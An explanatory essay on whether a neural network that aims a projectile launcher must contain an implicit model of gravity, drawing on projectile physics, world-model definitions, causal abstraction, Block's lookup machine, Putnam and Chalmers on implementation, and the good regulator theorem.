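# Does a model trained on a physics task contain an implicit model of gravity and dynamics?

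## The question, and the physics and machine learning behind it

In machine learning, an implicit model is a model of some part of the world that a trained system contains although nobody built it in. Suppose a neural network controls a launcher on level ground that fires every ball at 20 metres per second. Given the distance to a target, the network returns the angle at which to fire. Its code contains nothing about gravity, and it was trained on only some distances. It hits the target every time, even at distances left out of its training. The question is whether such a network contains a model of gravity and of how things move.

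There is a short argument that it must:

1. Where a ball lands depends on gravity, as well as on the speed and angle of the launch.
2. So a network that reliably hits targets at untrained distances has to return angles that vary with distance in the way gravity requires.
3. The network does reliably hit such targets.
4. Nothing could produce angles that vary in this way unless it encoded something that does the job of the law of gravity.
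5. So the network encodes something that does the law's job.

The first three steps are fairly safe because they rest on textbook physics and a record of hits, and the target is wide enough to allow small errors in the angles. The disputed step is inferring what the network contains from what it outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, decline to make that inference. Their counterexample is a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The program is never wrong, yet they find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Similarly, a launcher that looked up its angles in a long enough table and interpolated between entries would hit the target as reliably as one that calculated them from Newton's laws, and those are only two of the ways to build it.

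However, some theorems show that, under stated conditions, an agent that succeeds must contain a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that succeed at a sufficiently varied set of goals. Hitting a target with a single throw is a much narrower kind of success.

The phrase "functionally equivalent" in this argument comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote that when a man catches a ball, "something functionally equivalent to the mathematical calculations is going on" at some subconscious level. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) quote and reject the passage in *Homo Heuristicus*. They see no evidence that brains perform the calculations, and they cite experiments in which players rely on simple rules, such as running so that the angle of gaze to the ball stays constant. The launcher cannot use that rule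 because it cannot correct anything once the ball is in the air. But the example shows that a system can succeed at a task that physics describes with differential equations by doing something quite different from solving them.

Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, have a practical stake in the answer. If reliable success guarantees an implicit model, a researcher who finds none should blame her tools and keep looking. Otherwise, there may be no model to find. The answer also bears on what a system will do in untested conditions. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the controversy over world models comes from the question of whether good performance will carry over to cases unlike those in the test. Richens and colleagues add that access to an agent's model would help people predict its behaviour where safety is at stake.

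### The range formula and the laws behind it

How much physics does the launcher's task involve? Suppose there is no air resistance. The ball leaves the ground at speed v and at an angle θ above the horizontal, so it starts with a horizontal velocity of v cos θ and a vertical velocity of v sin θ. Nothing speeds it up or slows it down horizontally. Vertically, gravity takes away g metres per second of upward velocity every second, where g is about 9.8 on Earth. After t seconds the height of the ball is therefore

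y = (v sin θ) t − ½ g t².

The height is zero at two times, at launch (t = 0) and at landing, which comes at t = 2v sin θ / g. Multiplying the landing time by the horizontal velocity gives the distance covered, 2v² sin θ cos θ / g. Since 2 sin θ cos θ equals sin(2θ), the range R is

R = v² sin(2θ) / g.

The network has to invert this formula to get the angle from the distance: θ = ½ arcsin(gR / v²). At 20 metres per second the launcher can reach at most 40.8 metres, with a throw at 45°. A target at 20 metres needs an angle of 14.7°, one at 30 metres needs 23.7° and one at 40 metres needs 39.3°, so the angle rises more steeply as the distance increases. Every target short of the maximum also has a second solution, a high lob at 90° − θ. A network trained on an even mixture of low throws and lobs to minimise its average squared error would settle on the mean of the two angles, which is always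 45°, and would overshoot every target nearer than 40.8 metres.

Launch speed and gravity enter the formula only together, as v²/g, which is always 40.8 metres for one launcher on one planet. The task therefore doesn't force a network to represent gravity separately from launch speed, and the network could aim correctly using just one curve with one constant in it. The difference would show on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong and a throw that carried 30 metres on Earth would carry about 180. A network that represented gravity separately would need to change one number to aim correctly there, although it would still need some way to detect that the number had changed.

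The range formula follows from more general laws. Newton's second law, as NASA states it, equates the force on an object with the rate at which its momentum (mass times velocity) changes. When the mass is constant, force equals mass times acceleration, F = ma. Under Newton's law of gravitation, any two masses attract each other with a force proportional to each mass and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant of nature (physics.info, *Universal Gravitation*). When the two laws are combined for a ball near the ground, the ball's mass cancels, leaving an acceleration of GM/r², where M is the Earth's mass and r is the distance to its centre. This is about 9.8 metres per second squared, and it hardly changes during a throw because a few metres of height make almost no difference to a radius of some 6,400 kilometres.

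The same two laws govern the planets, but astronomers could predict the planets' motions before they knew those laws. Kepler's first law, published in 1609, says that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He arrived at it after trying for years to fit a circle to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. According to NASA's *Orbits and Kepler's Laws*, he did not know about gravity when he found his laws. Newton later derived them from gravitation, and his own laws correct Kepler's by observable amounts, according to the University of Rochester's *Newtonian Gravitation and the Laws of Kepler*.

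A Keplerian model predicts an orbit by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions. A Newtonian model computes the force at the planet's present position and uses it to calculate the motion. For a single planet the two can agree very closely, so you can't tell from a good forecast which one produced it. Researchers have trained networks on orbits and searched their internals for Newton's law.

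### Networks, states and policies

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed operation to the sum, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The units' outputs for a particular input are called the network's activations. Training sets the weights. It starts from random values, then repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs fall short and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the shortfall. Training can use worked examples, which here are distances paired with correct angles. It can also use trial and error, called reinforcement learning, in which a score records how close each ball landed and training makes high-scoring throws more likely.

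After training, a network's weights are fixed while its activations change with every input, which suggests where to look for an implicit model. The launcher's constant of 40.8 metres is the same for every throw, so if the network stores it at all, it does so in the weights. The distance to the current target must appear in the activations. If gravity varied between throws and the input gave some indication of its strength, we would expect to find that strength in the activations too.

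Many of the larger networks in this field are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a word fragment, an image patch or a planet's position at one moment. For each token, the network computes activations that draw on those of other tokens, weighting some more than others. Developers commonly train transformers to predict the next token from the ones before it, a task defined without reference to forces or masses.

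Three more terms, state, dynamics and policy, come from control theory. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines them for an agent that acts step by step in an environment. The state is the set of quantities that are enough to determine what happens next. For the ball in flight, these are four numbers, two for its position and two for its velocity. The dynamics is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, if there is one. Over a short time Δt, each coordinate of the ball's position changes by the matching velocity times Δt, and the vertical velocity falls by g times Δt. Repeating this step gives the ball's whole path. A policy maps what an agent observes, and its goal, to what it does.

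The launcher's network is a policy. It turns a distance into an angle and outputs nothing about the ball in mid-air. A model of the dynamics would predict where the ball will be a moment from now. Zhu treats policies and dynamics models as related. A policy predicts an action from the situation, a forward model predicts the result of an action, and an inverse model predicts which action led from one situation to another, so all three describe parts of one joint pattern of actions and outcomes. On that view, Zhu says, even a policy can implicitly contain a model of the world. But this relationship alone doesn't establish how much of the dynamics a given policy contains, and a policy for one-shot throws may need very little.

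### Two uses of "world model"

Researchers use the term "world model" in at least two senses. One is a representation of the present state. Li and colleagues use this definition and deliberately exclude any ability to simulate the results of actions. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network takes in camera images. The network contains a world model, in their sense, if a simple function, such as a linear formula, can compute the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's activations.

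In the other use, a world model predicts the next state. Richens and colleagues choose this one because an agent can plan with a predictor. They define a world model as any approximation of the environment's dynamics whose error stays within a known bound. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) draws a similar line between models for understanding and models for predicting, and notes that a system can do one well without the other. For example, it may infer the few facts that matter for a decision and still render the scene badly.

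The launcher shows why it matters which use is meant. Suppose a researcher finds the distance to the target in the network's activations. That is a representation of part of the state, but the distance was the input, so we would expect to find it there. Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could have read the same quantity straight from the input. The distance fails that condition, so finding it is not evidence about gravity. The claim that the network has an implicit model of gravity and dynamics is a claim about prediction, namely that the network contains something from which one could work out how the ball will move.

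*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) defines an implicit world model as one that keeps its knowledge of the world in learned representations, without running an explicit simulation. For the launcher, "implicit" means only that nobody built the model in or wrote it down, so a hidden predictor of the ball's flight would also count.

The term "world model" became common in machine learning after 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published *World Models*, about agents that could practise inside a learned simulation of a game. The idea is much older. In *世界模型* (2026), the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, as many others do.

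In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thinking relies on a "small-scale model", held in the nervous system, of the outside world and of the thinker's possible actions in it. An organism with such a model can test different actions without carrying them out, and can prepare for an emergency before it happens. In his account, the organism translates outside events into symbols, infers further symbols from them, and translates those back into events, or at least recognises the events when they occur. This covers both modern uses of "world model", since the symbols represent the current state of the world and the inference predicts its future states.

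Craik thought machines could do this too. One of his examples was the anti-aircraft predictor, a wartime machine for aiming guns at moving aircraft, which makes it a fairly close ancestor of the network with the launcher. He considered such a machine a model because it "works in the same way as the process it parallels", at least in the aspects under consideration. It need not look like the process, and he expected every working model to break down somewhere because each is a kind of analogy.

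That standard requires more than correct answers, but it is hard to say how much more. Another of Craik's examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that adds up oscillations of various frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the sea. No part of the machine represents the Moon's inverse-square pull on the water. Craik still counted it as a model because it works as the tide does "in certain essential respects". He gave no general test for which respects are essential, and anyone who says that a target-hitting network contains a model of gravity has to supply one.

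## What "functionally equivalent" could mean: four throwers that all hit the target

Craik gave no general test for when a machine works in the same way as the thing it parallels, and "functionally equivalent" needs such a test too. A system could match the law of gravity in its answers, in how its internal states follow one another, or in the steps it takes to reach an answer. An example small enough to check on a calculator shows how much systems that match in one of these ways can differ in the others.

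A launcher fires at 10 metres per second over level ground, with g at 9.81 metres per second squared. For a target 8 metres away, gR/v² in the range formula is 0.785, and its arcsine is 51.7°. The launcher can hit the target by firing at half that angle, about 25.9°, or with a lob at 64.1°. The low throw lasts 0.89 seconds and rises a little under a metre. If all targets stand between 2 and 8 metres away, and landing within 5 centimetres of the centre counts as a hit, at least four quite different systems would hit every time.

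One thrower is a stored table of the correct low angle for each whole centimetre from 2 metres to 8, with 601 entries in all. It returns the entry nearest to the target's distance, so the ball lands at most half a centimetre off.

Another thrower uses a fitted curve, a cubic polynomial with four coefficients. The curve passes through the correct angles at 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres, and at distances in between it puts the ball within about a centimetre of the target's centre. A cubic is easy to fit through four points, but there is no reason from mechanics to choose one.

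A simulator stores the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and a rule for moving an imaginary ball. It picks a trial angle, moves the ball in steps of a thousandth of a second until it lands, and compares the landing place with the target. It then raises the angle if the ball fell short or lowers it if the ball went too far. Each trial halves the range of possible angles, which starts as 0° to 45°, so a dozen trials narrow the answer to about a hundredth of a degree.

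Finally, a projectile can steer itself, so the launcher doesn't need to aim. The launcher always fires at 30°, and a camera in the projectile's nose tracks the target. Whenever the target drifts up or down in the camera's view, small thrusters push the projectile in the same direction, until it hits the target.

On the Moon, g is 1.62 m/s², so a 25.9° throw that travels 8 metres on Earth travels about 48 metres, and hitting a target at 8 metres takes an angle of only 3.7°. The table and the curve still return 25.9° and miss by about 40 metres. The simulator does the same until somebody changes its value of g from 9.81 to 1.62. The steering projectile hits the target without any adjustment, as long as its thrusters are strong enough to pull it down in time.

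### What the angles can reveal about gravity

The single constant in the range formula, v²/g, is 10.2 metres for this launcher. It would also be 10.2 metres for a slower launcher on the Moon that fires at 4.06 metres per second. The Moon launcher would therefore need the same angle as the Earth launcher at every distance, including 25.9° for a target at 8 metres. Engineers who collected training examples in the two places would get identical lists of distances and angles.

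Training a network on one list is therefore the same as training it on the other. No examination of its weights could show that it holds the Earth's gravity rather than the Moon's, because the data would be the same for both. In statistical terms, gravity is unidentifiable when the training data come from a launcher with one speed on one planet.

A richer task makes the lists from the Earth and the Moon differ. If the launch speed varies and the network receives it as an input, g is the only constant left in the formula. A moving target would also make the lists differ. The throw to 8 metres takes 0.89 seconds on Earth and 2.19 seconds from the slow launcher on the Moon, so a network that has to aim ahead of the target needs different angles in the two places.

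### Five senses of equivalence

In the weakest sense, two throwers are functionally equivalent if they produce the same output on the training cases. All four throwers pass if the output is where the projectile lands. If the output is the launch angle, the steering projectile fails, because it always launches at 30°. So even in this sense, anyone claiming equivalence has to say which output they are comparing.

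A stronger sense requires the same output in all cases, including new distances and changed gravity. The curve fails this test even under Earth's gravity. For a target at 10 metres, it returns 35.8° instead of the correct 39.4°, and the ball falls 33 centimetres short. The table also fails, because it has no entry for 10 metres.

Sameness of output puts no condition on internal states. For that, write f for the ball's dynamics over one short time step, z for the thrower's internal state and F for the rule that updates it. The thrower mirrors the ball's dynamics if there is a map φ from internal states to ball states such that

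φ(F(z)) = f(φ(z)).

The left side updates the internal state and then translates it, while the right side translates first and then lets the ball move. When the two always agree, mathematicians say that the map commutes with the dynamics. Craik's account of thinking has the same structure. The simulator meets this condition because F is its stepping rule and φ reads four stored numbers as the imaginary ball's position and velocity. The table and the curve go from distance to angle in one operation, so they have no sequence of states to translate. The steering projectile's camera readings change over time, but they record where the target appears, and its thrusters also take it off the ball's path.

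A system could also go through the right succession of states without those states having any effect on what it does. To rule this out, researchers intervene. They change an internal quantity and check whether the output changes as the law requires. The formal version is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose as an account of what it takes to implement a computation. They start with a detailed system L, such as a network, and a simpler model H, such as an algorithm, and treat both as sets of variables with rules that compute some from others. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

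τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Running the altered network and translating its output must give the same result as running the algorithm with the corresponding change. In the simulator, changing the stored gravity value from 9.81 to 1.62 changes the launch angle for an 8-metre throw from 25.9° to 3.7°, which is the correct angle under Newton's laws.

In the most demanding sense, systems are functionally equivalent only if they use the same procedure. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs it. Between 2 and 8 metres on Earth, the table, the curve and the simulator compute nearly the same thing by different algorithms. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn reserved the term "strong equivalence" for systems that share the algorithm as well as the answers, and he treated reaction times as evidence of it. Timing would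 also distinguish the simulator from the table. The simulator takes about 200 steps to run a trial throw near the correct angle for a target at 2 metres and nearly 900 for one at 8 metres, while the table takes equally long for both.

| Thrower | Same hits, 2 to 8 m | Same hits at other distances and gravities | Internal states map onto the ball's | Responds correctly to an intervention on gravity | Same procedure as a step-by-step calculation |
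|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | Yes | No | No | No, unless rescaling the distance counts | No |
| Fitted curve | Yes | No | No | No, unless rescaling the distance counts | No |
| Simulator | Yes | Yes, once it has the new g | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering projectile | Yes | Yes, if its thrusters are strong enough | No | No | No |

These senses of "functionally equivalent" don't rank neatly from weakest to strongest. The steering projectile handles changed gravity better than the simulator does, because it works without being given the new value, yet it fails every test of its internal workings. Success under new gravity is evidence that a system stores a value for gravity only when the system has to settle on its action before the throw. Fielders don't have to, because they use feedback to steer while the ball is in the air.

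The disputed step in the short argument for an implicit model was that producing the correct angles requires something functionally equivalent to the law. In the weakest sense of "functionally equivalent", this is true but nearly trivial, because 601 stored angles are equivalent to the law for 601 distances. In any of the three stricter senses that concern how a system works internally, it is false, because the table and the curve produce the correct angles without containing an equivalent of the law.

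The table carries information about gravity, since dividing any distance in it by the sine of twice the matching angle gives v²/g. But Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can be wrong. The simulator's 9.81 meets all three, and on the Moon it is wrong until somebody resets it. The table meets the first condition but not the second, because it never uses v²/g to find an angle. To adapt it to the Moon, one would have to rewrite all 601 entries.

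However, distance and gravity enter the range formula only as the product gR, so a target at 20 metres on the Moon needs the same angle as one at 3.3 metres on Earth, about 9.5°. The table therefore works for lunar targets between 12 and 48 metres away if their distances are first multiplied by 0.165. If that counts as an intervention on gravity, the table has a gravity variable, though most people would say that whoever did the multiplying supplied it. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't specify which translations to permit, and much of the dispute about implicit models depends on that choice.

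### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a much larger table to argue that what a system can do never settles what kind of process produces its behaviour. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. Imagine that programmers list all those in which one party's replies are sensible, and that a machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine will reply sensibly for an hour whatever the person types, but Block judged that it has "the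 intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies is the programmers'.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Starting from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller, Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a claim about what intelligence *is*. A defender of such a claim could add that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion of possibilities, but Block regards that as conceding the point, because it is a condition on the system's internal processing.

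The launcher's table needs no such defence, because it would fit on a few sheets of paper. For larger tasks, though, the objection from size becomes useful evidence about real networks. If the launch speed, gravity, wind and height of the target also vary, with a hundred values of each, the table needs 60 billion entries. A network with 10,000 weights couldn't store them one by one, so if it hits the target in all those conditions, it must be using something more compact than a table. That still doesn't prove it runs a simulation, because a smooth surface fitted to the data would be compact too.

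Another part of Block's argument is weaker for throwing than for conversation. He compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so the skill in his play is theirs. If an engineer filled the launcher's table by solving Newton's equations, its hits would likewise depend on her knowledge of physics. But she could instead fill it by recording practice throws. The entries would then come from falling balls, just as a trained network's weights may, so the source of its answers doesn't disqualify the table. A better objection is that each entry works for only one distance, and nothing in the table extends it to a case nobody recorded.

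Block also imagines a machine that imitates a person by computing the trajectories of all the elementary particles in the person's body. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, because when it appears to be doing philosophy it is really doing mechanics. But the question about a launcher is whether it does mechanics, and a machine like Block's would clearly have a model of dynamics.

### Rocks, walls and the choice of a map

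The equation φ(F(z)) = f(φ(z)) puts no limit on φ. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of freedom to argue that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof and replies to it.

A rock can be said to run an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, s₁ to s₇, all differ. If we define a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through the sequence abababa, which matches a run of the automaton when a is mapped to A and b to B. The philosopher John Searle argued similarly that his wall could count as implementing the word processor WordStar.

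The same trick works for a ball. If we map the state of a rock at each millisecond of a throw to the state of the ball at that millisecond, the rock satisfies the equation for as long as the throw lasts. But to write the map, we must already know the ball's whole path. A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, makes the general complaint that such maps merely spell out the computation step by step.

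Chalmers replies that an implementation has to support claims about what would have happened. Whenever the system is in state a, however it got there, it must go on to state b, even if that transition never came up on the run in question. The rock fails this requirement because slightly different surroundings would have sent it through different states. But Chalmers then shows that the requirement is easy to meet for automata without inputs, because a system needs only a reliable clock and a dial that stays where somebody sets it.

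A launcher made of a dial and a stopwatch shows the problem. The dial is set to the launch angle θ, and the stopwatch measures the elapsed time t. The internal state is the pair (θ, t), and F adds one millisecond to t. The map φ turns the pair into a distance of v cos θ · t, a height of v sin θ · t − ½gt², and the horizontal and vertical velocities. The equation now holds for every launch angle, including ones that nobody ever tries, but all of the mechanics is in φ and none is in the dial or the stopwatch.

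Adding inputs doesn't help much. A system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton whose pattern of inputs and outputs matches its own. Chalmers accepts the awkward result that a device that always outputs zero would, if given a dial and an input record, implement a program that tests numbers for primality and then outputs zero whatever the result.

His remedy is to require that each state be a list of components, in what he calls a combinatorial state automaton. Each component occupies its own region of the physical system and can vary independently of the others, and the rules have to hold for every combination. For the ball, this means separate parts for distance, height, horizontal velocity and vertical velocity. If the horizontal velocity doubles in mid-flight, the distance has to grow twice as fast while the height carries on as before. The simulator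 does this, but the dial and stopwatch can't, because turning the dial changes both velocities together.

A sham system could still pass if each component kept a record of all the others, but with three components the system would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ within 100 steps. Chalmers concedes that such systems are logically possible and that his account would wrongly accept them. He also concedes that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move a variable around in memory.

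In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) responds with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton passes through on one particular run. That may be a problem for theories of the mind, which are Bishop's concern, but it doesn't threaten claims about launchers, where what matters is what the system would do at a distance nobody has tried.

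### How much translation to allow

Trained networks tend to spread one variable over many units and to use one unit for several variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow researchers to translate the activations into new coordinates before looking for the variables. They describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find this algorithm in any grouping of the network's units, but they found it after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

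In the test, researchers run the network on one input and record the value of the part that supposedly holds the first comparison. They then run the network on another input, replace that part's value with the recorded one, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of swaps where the outputs match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

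With no restriction on the translation, the test can't distinguish between algorithms for the task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that any such algorithm can be mapped onto any network that meets five assumptions. The network performs the task correctly and is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to any of the outputs. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are. As a rough illustration of the problem, suppose a hidden layer keeps the distance to the target in some scrambled form. A flexible enough map can unscramble the distance and calculate any quantity you like from it, such as the ball's height after half a second, which then appears to have been in the layer all along.

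The experiments showed a bigger problem than the theorem did, because the maps worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. With flexible nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% accuracy on the paired-objects task in a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. There, the maps reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights.

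Some of their results are more encouraging. Linear maps, which can only combine the coordinates in fixed proportions, did well only as the model learned the task. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't been used to fit it. So accuracy on familiar cases may reflect the map more than the network.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition. Even a contorted map gives full control over the network's behaviour, and they call that implementation, though they deny that it always explains much. People who study a network nearly always want to know what it will do with untested inputs or after further training, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network itself works is little help with that. Geiger and colleagues also point out that theorems deriving an internal model from successful behaviour don't restrict the mapping either.

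*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps isn't enough. The researchers studied Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and used a linear map to look for a variable inside it that records whether to carry a one. They found a candidate. Inserting its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind worked. But when the researchers deleted the two directions that the map relied on, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right. The map had combined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from those without and one that moves the answer up or down by ten. The small drop in accuracy is strong evidence that the model did its adding some other way, though it isn't conclusive, since models can sometimes compensate for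 a deleted part.

A launcher could produce the same illusion. Suppose one direction in its network's activations responds to grey, lunar-looking ground in the camera image but doesn't affect the aim, while another direction lowers the launch angle. A map that combined the two would appear to find a gravity variable, because inserting that variable's value from a lunar picture would lower the angle. Matching the law under interventions is therefore necessary for containing it, but not sufficient. A better case would use a simple map, test it on distances and gravities not used to find it, and show that removing the supposed variable worsens the launcher's aim. Even then, other maps may also fit, because the alignment between a detailed model and a simpler one is generally not unique, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

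### Equivalent to which law?

So far "the law" has meant Newton's laws, but classical mechanics has other formulations. The Lagrangian formulation uses the difference between kinetic and potential energy, which for the ball is ½m(vₓ² + v_y²) − mgy. The ball takes a path for which the total of this quantity over the flight is stationary, meaning that a slight change to the path, with the same endpoints and flight time, barely changes the total. The Hamiltonian formulation replaces velocity with momentum, p = mv, and uses the total energy, H = (pₓ² + p_y²)/2m + mgy. The height then changes at the rate p_y/m and the vertical momentum at the rate −mg. Both formulations give a downward acceleration of g, and so the same parabola and the same 25.9°.

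Newton's laws let us calculate the ball's path moment by moment, as the simulator does. Looking for a stationary total means comparing whole paths instead, which suits the launcher's problem well. For a fixed starting point, target and launch speed, we add up the ball's momentum along the length of each path. The only paths that make this sum stationary are the throws at 25.9° and 64.1°. A network that found its angles this way would use a different procedure from the simulator, but we couldn't tell this from its throws.

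None of the three formulations is strictly a procedure. F = ma is a condition that the motion satisfies, and it doesn't specify how to calculate that motion, for example in steps of a millisecond. So "the same procedure as the law" has no definite meaning until someone names an algorithm. The simulator passed that test only because it was compared with a step-by-step calculation.

Requiring a map between states works better. Since momentum is mass times velocity, any internal state that translates into the ball's position and velocity also translates into its position and momentum. A network that mirrors Newton's version of the dynamics therefore also mirrors Hamilton's. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states the general principle that an abstraction remains valid after a reversible change of variables. It adds that agreement under interventions doesn't show which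 part of the detailed model represents which variable.

However, some of the difference between the two descriptions reappears under interventions. If the ball's mass doubles in mid-flight while its velocity is held fixed, the ball continues along the same path. If its momentum is held fixed instead, its velocity halves at once and it falls short. The two descriptions agree about every undisturbed throw, but "change only the mass" means something different in each. Anyone who claims that a network contains Newton's law in the interventional sense therefore has to say which variables stay fixed.

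For a ball without air resistance, then, "the law" is well defined as a rule for how states follow one another, and a network can be equivalent to that rule whichever formulation of mechanics the researcher prefers. Keplerian and Newtonian models of an orbit, however, are rival models rather than reformulations of one law, and their predictions differ once a third body pulls on the planet.

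## When success at control implies a model: the theorems

A launcher can aim correctly by using a lookup table, so accurate throws alone don't show that it contains anything like the laws of motion. Since 1970, however, engineers, mathematicians and AI researchers have published theorems in which success at control does imply a model. The theorems differ in how much success they require and in how they define a model, and some of the definitions are broad enough to include the table.

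### Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is a device that keeps some outcome steady while its surroundings vary. In their setup, the system's state S and the regulator's action R together determine the outcome Z. Suppose S is the weather, either cold or mild, R is whether a heater is on or off, and Z is the room's temperature. The room stays at 20°C if the heater is on in cold weather or off in mild weather. It falls to 10°C if the heater is off in cold weather, and rises to 30°C if the heater is on in mild weather.

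Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome, −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes spread out. Suppose cold and mild days are equally common. A heater that is on when it is cold and off when it is mild produces 20°C every day, so the entropy is zero. A heater that is always on produces 20°C half the time and 30°C the other half, so the entropy is one bit.

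The proof starts from a regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible. If it sometimes responded to the same state with two actions that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy further by always taking the action whose outcome was already more common overall. That contradicts the assumption, so each state leads to only one outcome. Several actions might still produce that outcome, but choosing among them at random would add needless complexity, so the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same one. Its action is therefore a function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by calling the regulator a model of the system.

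Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that this notion of a model is far too weak, because a regulator that just copies its input would qualify. Richens and colleagues add that a regulator that takes the same action in every state could qualify too. If a room is so well insulated that it stays at 20°C in any weather, a heater that is always off is a perfect regulator, and by this definition it is a model of the weather. Wentworth also points out that in the proof, the regulator has direct access to the system's state, so it doesn't need to reconstruct it.

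For the launcher, S is the distance to the target, R is the launch angle and Z is the gap between the target and where the ball lands. The theorem implies only that the best and simplest launcher uses one angle for each distance. The stored table meets this condition. A launcher that overshoots every target by exactly three metres also meets it, because entropy measures how much the outcome varies, not which outcome occurs.

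Wentworth's repaired version is more informative. His regulator receives information in two parts and has to store something in between. For example, a launcher arrives on an unknown planet, where its camera records the fall of a dropped ball. The launcher then loses the recording, except for whatever it has stored, before it receives the distance to a target. The correct launch angle depends on gravity, so the launcher must have stored something from which gravity can be worked out.

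Wentworth proves this under four conditions. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, receives its information in stages and stores as little as it can. The later tasks must also vary enough that any two different conclusions about the system would call for different actions in at least one task. What the regulator stores is then equivalent to a probability distribution over the system's states, given the information from the first stage. "Equivalent" allows any encoding, so the launcher could store g, 1/g or the time the ball took to fall. But the theorem only concerns storing a fact about the planet. It doesn't require the launcher to calculate a flight, because the launcher could look up the stored number and the distance in a two-way table.

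### Regulation without a model

Steam engines had a very good regulator, James Watt's centrifugal governor, long before anyone proved theorems about regulators. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made it famous among cognitive scientists in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). The governor is a spindle, driven by the engine, with two hinged arms that each carry a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

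Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. Watt's governor has no such steps. Its arms and the engine influence each other continuously, and van Gelder argued that the relation between them is too close for one to represent the other. In his view, differential equations describe that relation better than the concept of representation does.

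The governor also depends on gravity without storing any value for it. At a steady speed, the arms hang at an angle θ from the vertical given by cos θ = g/(lω²), where l is the length of an arm and ω is the spindle's rate of rotation. On the Moon, the arms would reach any given angle at about 41% of the speed they need on Earth, so the valve would close too early and the engine would run far too slowly.

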